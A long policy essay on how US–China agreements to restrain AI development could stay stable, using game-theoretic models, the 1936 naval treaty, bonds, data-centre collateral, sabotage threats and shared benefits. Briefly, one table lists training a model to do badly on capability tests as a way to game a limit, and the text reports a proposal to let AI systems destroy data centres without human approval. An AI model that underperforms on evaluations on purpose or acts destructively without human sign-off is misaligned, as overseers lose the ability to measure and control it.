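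The refusal to delay deployment is more striking because many of the players understood the danger and had been arguing for safety in their roles. But they were playing governments and companies as they imagined them, so the games are most directly evidence of how people familiar with AI between 2020 and 2024 expected powerful rivals to behave. Those expectations could matter in their own right if officials share them.

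## Limits and inspections that adjust as AI advances

In the simulated races, at least one team usually broke an agreement to slow down when it could do so in secret. A state gains from a secret breach by building a lead before its rival finds out and responds. Faster AI progress makes that lead larger, even if inspectors work as quickly as before.

### Detection lag and doubling time

Suppose one state pauses while the other secretly continues at full speed, and the breach stays hidden for four months. The cheating state reaches twice its rival's level if AI capability doubles every four months, and four times its rival's level if capability doubles every two months.

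| Detection lag | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 8 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |

Each time the doubling time halves, inspectors have to work twice as fast to keep the gain from a breach from growing. The lag between breach and response also continues after an inspector finds something, because the injured government still has to confirm the evidence, decide what to do and restart its own programme.

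Suppose that reaching twice the rival's level is worth 2 to the cheat and that the gain is proportional to the lead, so four times is worth 6 and sixteen times is worth 30. With a four-month lag, a round lasts four months. If δ is 0.9 per round and restraint yields a surplus of 2 per round, a breach forfeits future surplus worth 18. Restraint then holds at a doubling time of two months, when cheating gains 6, but fails below about 1.2 months, when it gains more than 18. Halving the lag would shrink the lead the cheat could build and bring the punishment sooner.

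The proportional gain is an assumption. Capability has no natural unit, and a system that scores twice as high on some measure may be worth much more or much less than twice as much to a government.

### Stopping when news travels slowly

Slow detection also hurts a state that wants to stop, because it falls behind until its rival notices and stops too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) studies this problem. In its model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and neither can restart after stopping. The danger depends on how far the leader has advanced, and it ends when both have stopped.

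If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a ceiling on how far they advance, because a firm that stops there can count on its rival to stop too. The ceiling is the level at which a firm that assumed its rival's technology would stay fixed would expect to gain no more profit from further progress than it would lose to the hazard. There is also a floor, the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress.

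In one of the paper's examples, the firms compete for shares of a prize, and the formulas give a floor of about 1.9 units of development and a ceiling of about 3.5. Doubling the weight the contest gives to being ahead raises the ceiling to 4.7. As in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the size of the prize makes no difference.

The ceiling depends on the danger ending when development stops. If systems already built remain dangerous, a firm compares the growth of its profits with the growth of the danger, discounted for the risk it already faces. With the same numbers, this comparison gives no ceiling. This is a reason to agree on a limit before the dangerous systems exist.

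Fudenberg and Koh then assume that news of a stop arrives after a random delay, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium if the average delay is too long. In their main numerical example, the cutoff is an average delay of 15 units of time, although a race would last only one unit on average before disaster. The cutoff is this long because stopping together is worth 8.5 times as much as racing, so even a 6 per cent chance that the news arrives before the disaster makes stopping worthwhile. If a firm's profits grew with each step forward at a rate of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoff would fall to 5.6, so faster-growing profits require faster detection here too.

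Firms still overshoot the ceiling when detection is quick, because each would rather stop second. But the second firm to stop gains only the small lead it builds before it learns that the other has stopped, while both lose by continuing. When detection is fast, the expected overshoot is therefore at most roughly proportional to the average detection delay.

### How better monitoring can hurt

Trust matters as well as speed. Trust here is the probability that the rival is an ordinary firm, which would stop if it saw the other stop, rather than one that never stops. Two ordinary firms can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Calculated from the formulas for the same example, the trust needed rises with the delay for one of these approaches and falls for the other.

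| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5% | 24% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 | 12% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 29% | 6% |

Faster news that a firm has stopped makes it safer to stop first, because an ordinary rival will follow sooner. But it also gives each firm a reason to ignore the agreed date and keep racing until it has confirmation that its rival has stopped, and if both firms do this, neither stops.

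With an average delay of 3, every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is below 7.5 per cent. Between 7.5 and 24 per cent, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Above 24 per cent, a firm can benefit from stopping first, and the chance that two ordinary firms race for ever has an upper limit that falls as trust rises.

Suppose trust is 8 per cent and better monitoring shortens the delay. At a delay of 3, the firms can stop together. At a delay of 2 or 1, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At a delay of 0.25, stopping first can be worthwhile, although two ordinary firms could still have up to a 60 per cent chance of racing for ever. If trust were 20 per cent, that upper limit would be 7 per cent.

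Two governments that improved their inspections gradually could pass through the same bad range. They might avoid it by introducing strict inspections all at once. Alternatively, inspectors could announce a stop only after confirming that both sides had stopped, so neither side would gain by waiting for news. But then a state that stopped alone could not count on its rival hearing about it and stopping too.

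Real governments can restart a programme they have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling no longer holds in that case, because threats to resume can sustain a race beyond it. The same threats can also sustain a stop below the ceiling.

### Loosening the limit when temptation rises

When inspectors cannot work any faster, the two states can reduce the temptation to cheat by loosening the limit. If the agreement allows both to advance at half speed, a state that complies also advances while its rival cheats. With a four-month lag and a doubling time of two months, the cheater then builds a twofold lead instead of a fourfold one.

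To keep a violator's lead to a factor of two with that lag, the agreement could require a complete pause if capability doubles every four months. It would have to allow development at half speed if capability doubles every two months. If capability doubles every month, it would have to allow three-quarters of full speed and so would restrain very little.

Bagwell and Staiger (1990), in *A Theory of Managed Trade*, studied a version of this trade-off in which countries set tariffs in a repeated game while the volume of trade fluctuates. A country gains more from breaking an agreement on low tariffs when trade is heavy. The agreement therefore keeps tariffs low in normal times but allows "special" protection during surges, which reduces the volume of trade and with it the temptation to cheat. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms lower their prices during a boom for much the same reason.

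Bown and Crowley (2013) tested the theory on antidumping and safeguard tariffs, which governments impose in response to imports. They found that these tariffs largely fit the theory, and adding measures of domestic political pressure did not change their key findings.

However, trade surges end, and tariffs can then come down again. If the temptation to breach an AI agreement rose permanently, the limits would have to be loosened permanently, and loosened again with each further rise. This happens in the earlier example of restraint by degrees, where the level that two states can sustain falls by a third each round. Looser limits also allow more dangerous systems, whereas a higher tariff mostly makes goods more expensive. Loosening by rule therefore suits temporary temptations, such as those during a military crisis or an election year, better than the steady growth of AI's value.

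Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled escape clauses, which let a country temporarily suspend its obligations if it accepts a penalty agreed in advance. In their model, political pressure for protection rises unpredictably in both countries, and the clause lets a government give in to it without ending the agreement. They found that such clauses make agreements more durable and easier to reach, since states know that the division of the long-term gains can change. This flexibility could help a leading and a trailing AI power that cannot agree on a permanent ratio between their caps.

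The price has to be high enough to prevent routine use and low enough that a state under real pressure pays it instead of cheating. Suppose a round of racing alone is normally worth 2, and 4 under pressure. A price of 3 would then work. If the temptation grew by 50 per cent a round, the normal gain would reach 4.5 in round 2 and a state would pay the price every time, so the price would have to rise with the stakes.

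A government also knows more about its own political troubles than its rival does, so it can exaggerate them. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) examines this problem in self-enforcing agreements between governments. In an AI agreement, an escape clause that depended on public events would be harder to abuse than one that depended on a government's own account of the pressure it faced.

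### The escalator clause of 1936

Britain, France and the United States wrote adjustable limits into the naval treaty they signed in London on 25 March 1936. The text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a calibre of 14 inches. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any power that had signed the Washington naval treaty of 1922 failed to accept 14 inches by 1 April 1937. Japan, which had signed the 1922 treaty but not the new one, declined the 14-inch limit on 27 March 1937, according to Hansard (1937), the record of debates in the British Parliament.

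The limit then rose automatically, but too late for Britain. According to Navy General Board, a naval history website, Britain had to order the guns for its first new battleships in late 1936, before the deadline, and so built them with 14-inch guns. An automatic trigger protects a state only if it takes effect before the state has to commit its money.

Article 25 provided a different safeguard for the limit on tonnage. If a power outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the limits, each party could depart from them as far as it thought its security required. A party that planned to do so had to notify the others, explain why and consult them on keeping the departure small. Three months after the first notification, it was free to act.

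In early 1938 the three powers heard that Japan was building battleships of 46,000 tons and, as Time magazine reported, asked whether it was true. Japan refused to give details and called the request unfair because it implied that Japan was violating treaties it had not signed (Press Association, *Details Refused*). Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, admitted on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship over the limit (Hull, 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). He argued that Japan's refusal to provide information itself affected American security. Britain and the United States had given notice by 2 April.

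The suspicion was correct, but the rumoured size was too low. Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato* on 4 November 1937. It carried 18.1-inch guns and displaced about 64,000 tons in normal trim, or somewhat less on the treaty's measure, which excluded fuel.

The three powers then had to choose a new limit. Hull at first wanted no limit. Ambassador Kennedy reported on 12 April that the British thought any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none (*The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*). The French feared that without a limit, other European navies would start building larger ships. In May, Hull offered either a limit of 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns or complete freedom for each power (*The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*).

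On 30 June 1938 the three signed a protocol raising the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and leaving the gun limit at 16 inches. The navy minister told Parliament, according to Hansard (1938), that the new tonnage limit was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest the parties could agree on. Britain announced that for the time being it would build nothing above 40,000 tons. It also signed a similar protocol with Germany the same day.

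The clause kept a common limit among the three parties at a time when each could have abandoned limits. It did not restrain Japan. The United States chose the new limit after studying its own needs, and Britain and France had to accept it because the treaty freed all three from any limit if consultations failed. If the treaty had instead kept the limit at 35,000 tons when consultations failed, Britain would have been in the stronger position.

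The timing suited battleships because the *Yamato* took four years to build, and the new limit came nearly eight months after its keel was laid. If AI capability doubled every four months, a cheat could reach four times its rival's level in that time, and about 1.7 times during the three-month consultation alone.

The treaty also addressed the detection lag among its members. No party could lay the keel of a warship of the main types until four months after the others had received its details. An AI agreement could similarly require each state to register a large training run before starting it. Inspectors would then only have to look for unregistered runs, though a data centre is easier to disguise than a battleship in a dockyard.

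### Caps that follow an index

A cap on computing power weakens as training methods improve, even if nobody breaks it. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every year, then after three years a state that stays within a fixed cap can do what would once have required eight times as much. To keep the same limit on capability, the cap would have to fall to one-eighth of its original level. The parties could write this adjustment into the agreement by tying the cap to an index of training efficiency.

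The interval between reviews then matters in a similar way to the detection lag. If inspectors update the cap once a year and the computing power needed halves every year, just before each update a state can be up to twice as far along as intended. If that requirement halves every four months, the state can be up to eight times as far along.

| What the limit follows | How the limit moves | How a state could game it |
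|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of training methods | The computing cap falls as methods improve | Hide a better method |
| Measured capability of AI systems | The cap tightens when systems pass set tests | Train a model to do badly on the tests, or never submit the strongest one |
| Progress in safety research | The limit rises as people learn to control stronger systems | Promote flattering results |
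| Development outside the agreement | The limit rises if an outsider exceeds it | Exaggerate what the outsider has built |

An efficiency index gives states a reason to hide their discoveries. Suppose that a state privately discovers a method twice as efficient as its rival's. If it keeps the method secret, it gets twice as much from the same cap. If it declares the method, inspectors halve the cap, and the state loses its advantage. An index based only on published research does not rely on such declarations, but it lags behind advances that laboratories keep secret.

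When a state hides a method or rigs a test, its rival has a reason to investigate. A safety index is harder to protect because both governments may want the limit it sets to rise. Each could accept the other's optimistic evidence, and the agreement would loosen without either side cheating the other. The index therefore needs an assessor who gains nothing from a higher limit.

Who sets the index matters as much as the formula. The proposed treaty against premature superintelligence would make the United States and China the initial members of its governing council. If both had to approve every change, either could block one, so the rule for what happens after a deadlock would largely decide the outcome. A computing cap that stayed fixed would favour the state whose methods were improving faster, while one that fell automatically would hurt the state that relied more on its chip supply. A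 formula agreed in advance spares the two governments from bargaining when the stakes are higher, but it binds them to a guess about how the technology will develop.

An agreement with scheduled reviews faces a further problem if it also has a final date. The 1936 treaty was to expire at the end of 1942, and its parties planned to begin consultations in late 1940 for a 1941 conference that might reduce the size of battleships. A fixed expiry gives both sides a known last round, from which restraint can unravel. The plan to pause AI in 2035 and restart in 2040 has a similar weakness, since each country would have reason to spend the last years of the pause preparing for the restart.

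Each review could instead extend the agreement by the number of years since the previous one, so that the final date never came close. This would work only while both governments expected the next review to succeed. Each would have reason to doubt that if the temptation to defect kept growing faster than the surplus from restraint.

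## Bonds, collateral and interdependence as penalties

Once the temptation to breach outgrows the value of future restraint, two states need something else to lose. Collateral, K, is something of value that a state forfeits if its rival catches it in breach. Suppose the rival discovers a breach with probability m, and an undiscovered breach costs the cheat nothing. In the example where the temptation grows by 50 per cent a round and future restraint is worth 18, restraint then holds if

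G ≤ m(K + 18).

If inspectors catch half of all breaches, restraint needs no collateral until round 4. From then on, the required amount rises quickly.

| Round | Temptation | Collateral needed if restraint will last | Collateral needed if restraint is about to end | Fixed bond | Bond growing by 10% a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.1 | 2.3 | 20.3 | 40 | 58.6 |
| 5 | 15.2 | 12.4 | 30.4 | 40 | 64.4 |
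| 6 | 22.8 | 27.6 | 45.6 | 40 | 70.9 |
| 7 | 34.2 | 50.3 | 68.3 | 40 | 77.9 |
| 8 | 51.3 | 84.5 | 102.5 | 40 | 85.7 |
| 9 | 76.9 | 135.8 | 153.8 | 40 | 94.3 |
| 10 | 115.3 | 212.7 | 230.7 | 40 | 103.7 |

### How long a bond lasts

With a fixed bond of 40, restraint ends after round 5, assuming that both governments take their bonds back when the agreement lapses. The bond would be large enough through round 6 if they expected restraint to continue, but both can see that it will be too small in round 7. In round 6 they therefore have no future restraint to lose and would need a bond of 45.6.

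Without a bond, the same reasoning would make restraint collapse in every round back to round 0. The bond prevents this because a state caught defecting in round 5 loses 40 whether or not anyone would have held back in round 6. A bond can therefore protect the early years of an agreement even if the temptation to defect will eventually exceed it.

The two states could index the bond to the value of AI, but each can post only what it owns and can afford to lose. If that amount starts at 40 and grows by 10 per cent a round, restraint lasts through round 7, two rounds longer than with the fixed bond. Better detection also helps. Catching 90 per cent of breaches instead of half cuts the collateral needed in round 10 from 212.7 to 110.1, but perfect detection cuts it only to 97.3.

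Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, expect America's largest technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 per cent of the country's output. A bond worth even one year of that spending would be hard to get through Congress. A government might also treat losing that much money as an attack, and a holder who feared that response would hesitate to seize the bond.

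False alarms also limit how large the bond can be. If inspectors wrongly report a breach in 1 per cent of rounds, a state that keeps to the agreement still loses 1 per cent of its bond each round on average. With a bond of 212.7, that is 2.1 a round, more than the surplus of 2 that restraint brings, so the state would do better not to sign. If forfeited bonds went to the rival, the losses would even out as long as errors fell equally on both sides, but each side would then gain from reporting breaches that never happened.

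### Who holds the hostage

Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) is about firms that cannot rely on courts to enforce a contract. A buyer can reassure a supplier by handing over a "hostage" that it will lose if it cancels its order, but the supplier may then try to provoke a cancellation so that it can keep the hostage. Good collateral is therefore worth a great deal to its owner and little to the holder. Williamson advised a king who loves two daughters equally to offer the ugly one as a hostage, because the captor is less likely to want to keep her.

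| Collateral | Who holds it | Who declares a breach | Would the holder gain by taking it? | Does its value rise with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money in escrow | A bank in a third country | An arbitrator | Yes | Only if the owner adds to it |
| Data centres abroad | The host country, within the rival's reach | The rival | Only if it could run them | Yes |
| Chips that need the rival's codes | The rival | The rival | Little, since blocked chips are useless to everyone | Yes |
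| Supplies of chips, minerals or cloud services | The exporting country | The exporting country | Yes, as leverage in other disputes | Yes, until the buyer finds a substitute |

Money fails Williamson's test because it is worth as much to the holder as to the owner. Depositing it in a neutral bank reduces the problem, but the bank's government may have its own disputes with the depositor. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves, much of it held in Belgium. A Chinese official asked to deposit a bond in Europe would wonder whether it might be frozen in a war over Taiwan.

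### Data centres within the rival's reach

The most detailed proposal for AI collateral is Plan A, the scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which includes the pause in 2035 and the restart in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the United States and China would begin by jointly controlling the supply of new AI chips, tracing existing chips and moving them to data centres that the other country could audit. The project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to win a decisive advantage.

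The collateral is the computing power built after the deal. America would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, each within the other's reach. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending a code. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained the choice in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Codes can disable the chips without bloodshed but might be hacked, while location is a cruder safeguard that is harder to fake. Nothing like the codes exists yet at this scale, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI runs across many machines, so no single switch would shut it down.

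Data centres of this kind come close to passing Williamson's test. Kokotajlo expects that staff would destroy their own chips if the rival moved to seize the site, so the rival would gain nothing usable. The collateral also grows, because each further year of the deal gives both economies more to lose if it breaks down.

The same growth raises the temptation to cheat, because the collateral is the equipment a cheat would race with, so G rises along with K. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's computing power would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 under the plan, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would run 25 times faster than it would have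 without the extra chips. In 2040 it would run about 600 times faster, and a year of progress would take less than a day.

Forethought would rather freeze chip production at first and let software improve slowly. Kokotajlo called this a reasonable alternative, but objected that a state can destroy a data centre, whereas nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Under the collateral condition, a frozen stock of chips is closer to a fixed bond. The temptation to defect would eventually exceed its value, but perhaps much later.

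### Whether the holder would use it

A state that destroyed its rival's data centres under Plan A would have to expect to lose its own. Let s be the chance that it would go ahead anyway. Restraint then requires

G ≤ m(sK + 18).

In round 10, with m at 0.5 and collateral worth 300, the chance s that the collateral is taken must be at least 71 per cent for restraint to hold. Doubling the collateral does not raise the expected penalty if it also halves s. If both economies come to depend more heavily on AI, the penalty K rises, but so does the punisher's own loss, and s may fall.

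Forethought regards this as the plan's most serious weakness. Under nuclear deterrence, America does not strike Russia because Russia would strike back. The same logic stops America from destroying China's data centres, but the plan needs America to be willing to destroy them if China cheats. Punishment might not even remove the cheat's lead, because the cheat could copy its models elsewhere before its data centres were destroyed.

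China would have a further reason to hesitate before carrying out the threat. In the plan's figures for 2040, America has 35 per cent of the world's computing power and China 20 per cent. Each country also keeps chips in storage, beyond the rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. America has 80 per cent of the stored chips and China 8 per cent. If China carried out the threat, its computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. A Chinese government that cared about relative gains would be reluctant to do that, and an American government that knew this would have less to fear from breaking the deal.

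*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, warns that if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might destroy both sides' data centres on a pretext and come out ahead. It also argues that the signal for punishment would be unclear. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would have to judge whether a rival's training run was dangerous, and they often disagree. The critique finds no procedure in the plan for settling disputes short of destruction. One of the plan's authors replied that they would gladly adopt a better structure if someone proposed one, and that even the present one is better than no deal.

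Kokotajlo replies that the punishment is meant to be expensive to impose, so that nobody uses it over a tariff. He accepts that the threat might fail. A new American president might restart the race after some real progress in safety, and other governments might be too unsure of the danger to wreck their own economies over it. He still thinks such a deal is better than what will happen without one.

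Punishing harms the holder so much that smaller breaches can go unpunished. Suppose the holder would lose 100 by punishing and loses 60 from each step its rival takes beyond the limit. Two steps together do more harm than punishing would, but the holder faces them one at a time and never has reason to punish. Kokotajlo would rely on tariffs and ordinary diplomacy in such cases. Codes that a state could withhold for a tenth of the chips at a time might work better, because the state could then answer a small breach with little harm to itself.

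Forethought instead suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would bring s close to 1, but one false alarm could then ruin two economies. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with a plan meant to keep AI under control. Whoever decides, the response would have to be fast, since after 2033 a few days of deliberation could be too long. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, warns that exposed data centres create "use-it-or-lose-it pressures", because a state that fears losing them may strike or race first.

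*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives some formal support for penalties that hurt both sides. It models a race in which developers can be safe or unsafe, and players gradually imitate whoever does best. Suppose that unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large. If unsafe development has a 33 to 78 per cent chance of ending in disaster, everyone would be better off being safe, but unsafe play spreads anyway. Adding players who reply to unsafe play in kind, as in tit for tat, does not help. But if safe players who respond by bringing both sides to a halt are added, safety becomes the better bet throughout that range. These players punish by a fixed rule, so the model assumes that s is 1.

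### Dependence on the other side's exports

Trade already gives the United States and China something to lose, even without a treaty. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that American data centres rely on key components made in China and that Taiwan makes and packages most of the advanced chips. It predicts that moving these supply chains home would take years. China has relied on American-designed chips and on cloud services that rent them out.

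Both governments used this kind of leverage in 2025, though over trade and technology in general, not an AI agreement. In April the United States began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The same month, in response to American tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and electronics. Washington let H20 sales resume in the summer. In October Beijing announced much wider mineral controls, then suspended them for a year after the two presidents met in South Korea.

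These threats were credible and got results within months, which makes them tempting for other purposes. A government that used its leverage in a tariff dispute might have little left when its rival breached an AI agreement. Companies that lose sales also resist. Forethought cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against chip controls as a small example of the pressure a government would face not to carry out a much larger threat.

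A state that expects coercion also builds substitutes. The American defence department bought a large stake in MP Materials, a rare-earth producer, in July 2025, and in February 2026 the government announced a stockpile of critical minerals. China has gone further. Chan (2026) told a US House committee that it is pursuing a "full-stack approach", from chips and computing infrastructure to models and applications. Chinese regulators also summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected security flaws in the H20, including a possible remote shutdown feature, which Plan A would require Beijing to accept.

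If trade dependence is worth a constant 60 as collateral and half of breaches are caught, restraint lasts through round 6. If each side instead replaces a fifth of its remaining dependence every round, the collateral falls to 24.6 in round 4 and 19.7 in round 5, and restraint lasts only through round 4. Dependence that took decades to build can therefore lose its deterrent effect in the few years it takes to open mines and chip factories. A sudden effort to build substitutes is visible, though, and could warn a rival that a state is preparing to breach.

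Chip controls can damage other forms of collateral too. Kokotajlo thinks they have probably made a deal less likely, mainly because they encourage smuggling. If smugglers have scattered chips across China, even the Chinese government may not know where they all are, and it could not prove to the US that it had declared them all. He favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

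Cloud services are the easiest of these to withdraw, and they become more valuable as AI advances because the provider keeps installing newer chips. But the American provider would lose only a customer, so the collateral constrains only the customer's side. Rented access is closer to a reward for compliance than to a bond.

### Threatened sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the regime of preventive sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described, needs no deposit. The sabotage could range from a covert cyberattack to a strike on a data centre. The penalty seems to grow with the stakes, since a more threatening project gives the rival more reason to stop it.

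Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, replied that the threat of sabotage might not deter a state even if everyone believed it. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try to finish it.

Suppose that in the repeated game the rival detects every breach, and its sabotage wipes out the gain nine times out of ten. The expected gain from cheating is then a tenth of G, and the test for restraint holds through round 11 instead of round 5. But both governments can foresee that it fails in round 12. In round 11, a government that cheats therefore has no future restraint to lose and still expects to gain 17.3. Cheating also has a positive expected gain in every earlier round, so restraint unravels back to round 0. A bond could prevent this, but sabotage that only cancels the gain can't.

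A fairly small extra loss from sabotage, 1.7 in round 5 or 19.2 in round 11, would be enough to remove the gain from cheating in those rounds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe how such losses might arise. A state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and its rivals would escalate in stages, tying the harshest measures to the riskiest methods. They add that deterrence can be useful without stopping every project, if it steers states towards safer ones.

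The RAND critics also doubted that sabotage would work nine times out of ten. Mazarr, summarising their case, writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to block it. Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that states can already sabotage the most advanced projects, because the data centres are too large and give off too much heat to build underground easily, and security at most AI companies is lax. Covert damage to a training run is easier to imagine than a bombing campaign, but the target could also recover from it sooner.

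Gathering intelligence on a rival is the harder problem. The RAND critics thought spies could rarely show a rival's progress clearly enough to justify starting a war, and that no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a similar objection. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the threshold, meaning that a large fleet of AI systems engineers the next generation. They say most projections have this process taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves enough time to respond. One critic they answer, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks. If he is right, m is close to zero when the stakes are highest.

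Some argue that deterrence can work without precise thresholds, since nobody has tested exactly how large a cyberattack would provoke an American nuclear response. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because both sides would recognise an attack on a power grid, while a company might drift into autonomous research over many months without any official deciding to cross a line.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compare the scheme unfavourably with nuclear deterrence, where retaliation is reliable and the attacker is easy to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage needs neither condition, because it comes before a breakthrough and not in revenge for one. But for an agreement to work, a cheating state must understand why it was punished. A state whose training run failed for no clear reason might blame its own engineers or a third country.

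The RAND critics' most serious objection is that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja think any race to superintelligence would create this danger, and that agreed warnings, inspections and stages of escalation would reduce it. They are probably right that governments would consider sabotage even without a doctrine that called for it. But a doctrine that both sides agreed to would look much like an ordinary treaty with inspections and penalties, and would have to solve the same problems of who declares a breach and on what evidence.

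Mazarr and Frelinger and Mueller want to make AI systems harder to attack, which would weaken this penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja treat such hardening as a possible sign of hostile intent. Protecting some targets but not others could settle part of the disagreement. If both countries hardened their power grids, hospitals and military networks but left their largest data centres exposed, a lasting lead would be worth less to the winner, and the threat of sabotage would keep most of its force.

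## Benefits of cooperation that grow with AI's value

Collateral makes a breach more expensive. Two states can also make the agreement itself more valuable by adding a cooperation dividend, a benefit that each state receives only while it keeps to the agreement. The dividend raises the surplus W, and a state that breaches loses the dividend along with its rival's restraint.

How long this keeps an agreement stable depends on how fast the surplus grows. Suppose δ is 0.9, temptation and surplus both start at 2, and temptation grows by 10 per cent a round.

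| Growth of the surplus per round | Future loss from a breach in round 0 | Restraint passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | Through round 23 |
| 5% | 34.4 | Through round 61 |
| 10% | 198 | For ever |

In the first two rows, both governments can foresee the failure, so restraint can unravel long before round 24 or round 62. A dividend does less than a bond to prevent this, because the dividend would end with the agreement anyway.

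A dividend can start small if it grows as fast as the temptation to defect. With the original surplus fixed at 2, a dividend that starts at just over 0.02 and grows by 10 per cent a round would sustain restraint indefinitely. That figure is unreliable because almost all of the dividend's value lies in the distant future. If there is a 5 per cent chance each round that the agreement ends for an unrelated reason, the dividend has to start at about 0.13.

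### Who pays

Suppose two states each have a constant surplus of 2 per round and face the same growing temptation. Both pass the test through round 23. If one state pays the other 1 at the start of each round, the recipient's surplus rises to 3 and it passes through round 27, but the payer's surplus falls to 1 and it passes only through round 15. The payment therefore shortens the agreement by eight rounds.

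Cash helps sustain restraint only if the recipient is much more tempted to defect than the payer. Otherwise, the benefit must be worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver. Access to an AI model may qualify, because serving another user costs little compared with building the model. A safety method may also qualify, because the giver still has it after sharing it.

### Possible dividends

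*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides what countries could share into the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. Countries could also take part in joint projects and joint defence. The table gives a rough judgement of each option, where "break out" means to leave the agreement and race ahead.

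| Dividend | Does its value grow with AI? | Can the giver stop it after a breach? | Does it help the recipient break out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Yes | Yes, almost at once | Somewhat |
| Chips | Yes, though each chip ages | Only future deliveries | A great deal |
| Safety research | Yes | Only future results | Sometimes |
| A joint project | Yes | It can expel the other side's staff, but they keep what they learned | A great deal |
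| Revenue or equity shares | Yes, automatically | Yes, if the companies are on its territory | Only as money |
| Protection against rogue actors | Yes | Yes, at some danger to itself | Slightly |

Access to AI models is the easiest benefit to control, because the provider can choose which model to offer, monitor how the customer uses it and close the account after a breach. But access still helps a customer that wants to break out of the agreement, since it could use the model to write code for its own AI research or train its own systems on the model's answers.

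Chips keep working after a breach unless the seller can disable them. According to Fudan University, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. The US export rules of January 2026 also require sellers to pay the US government a share of the revenue. Chips that Chinese companies can already buy commercially are worth little as a reward for restraint.

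Safety research is politically easier to share. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that joint research might succeed even if more ambitious schemes fail, and that the first step is to bring Chinese experts into existing international forums. The risks of sharing depend on the research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers whether a collaboration would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar problem with nuclear safety, where sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust.

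A state that fears an accident in its rival's laboratory will want the rival to have good safety methods even after a breach, so it would be reluctant to withhold them. A benefit that continues after a breach adds nothing to the surplus. Sharing safety research could still help restraint, because in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model firms give up less growth by holding back when safety progress is faster.

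Joint protection against terrorists and criminals is also a weak reward for restraint, because a country that cut it off would expose itself to attacks or epidemics that began in the other. Dennis and colleagues mention AI that defends computer networks or spots new pathogens in public health data, and note that the United States already shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions. Countries would probably continue such arrangements during a quarrel, so the threat of ending them can't do much to prevent one.

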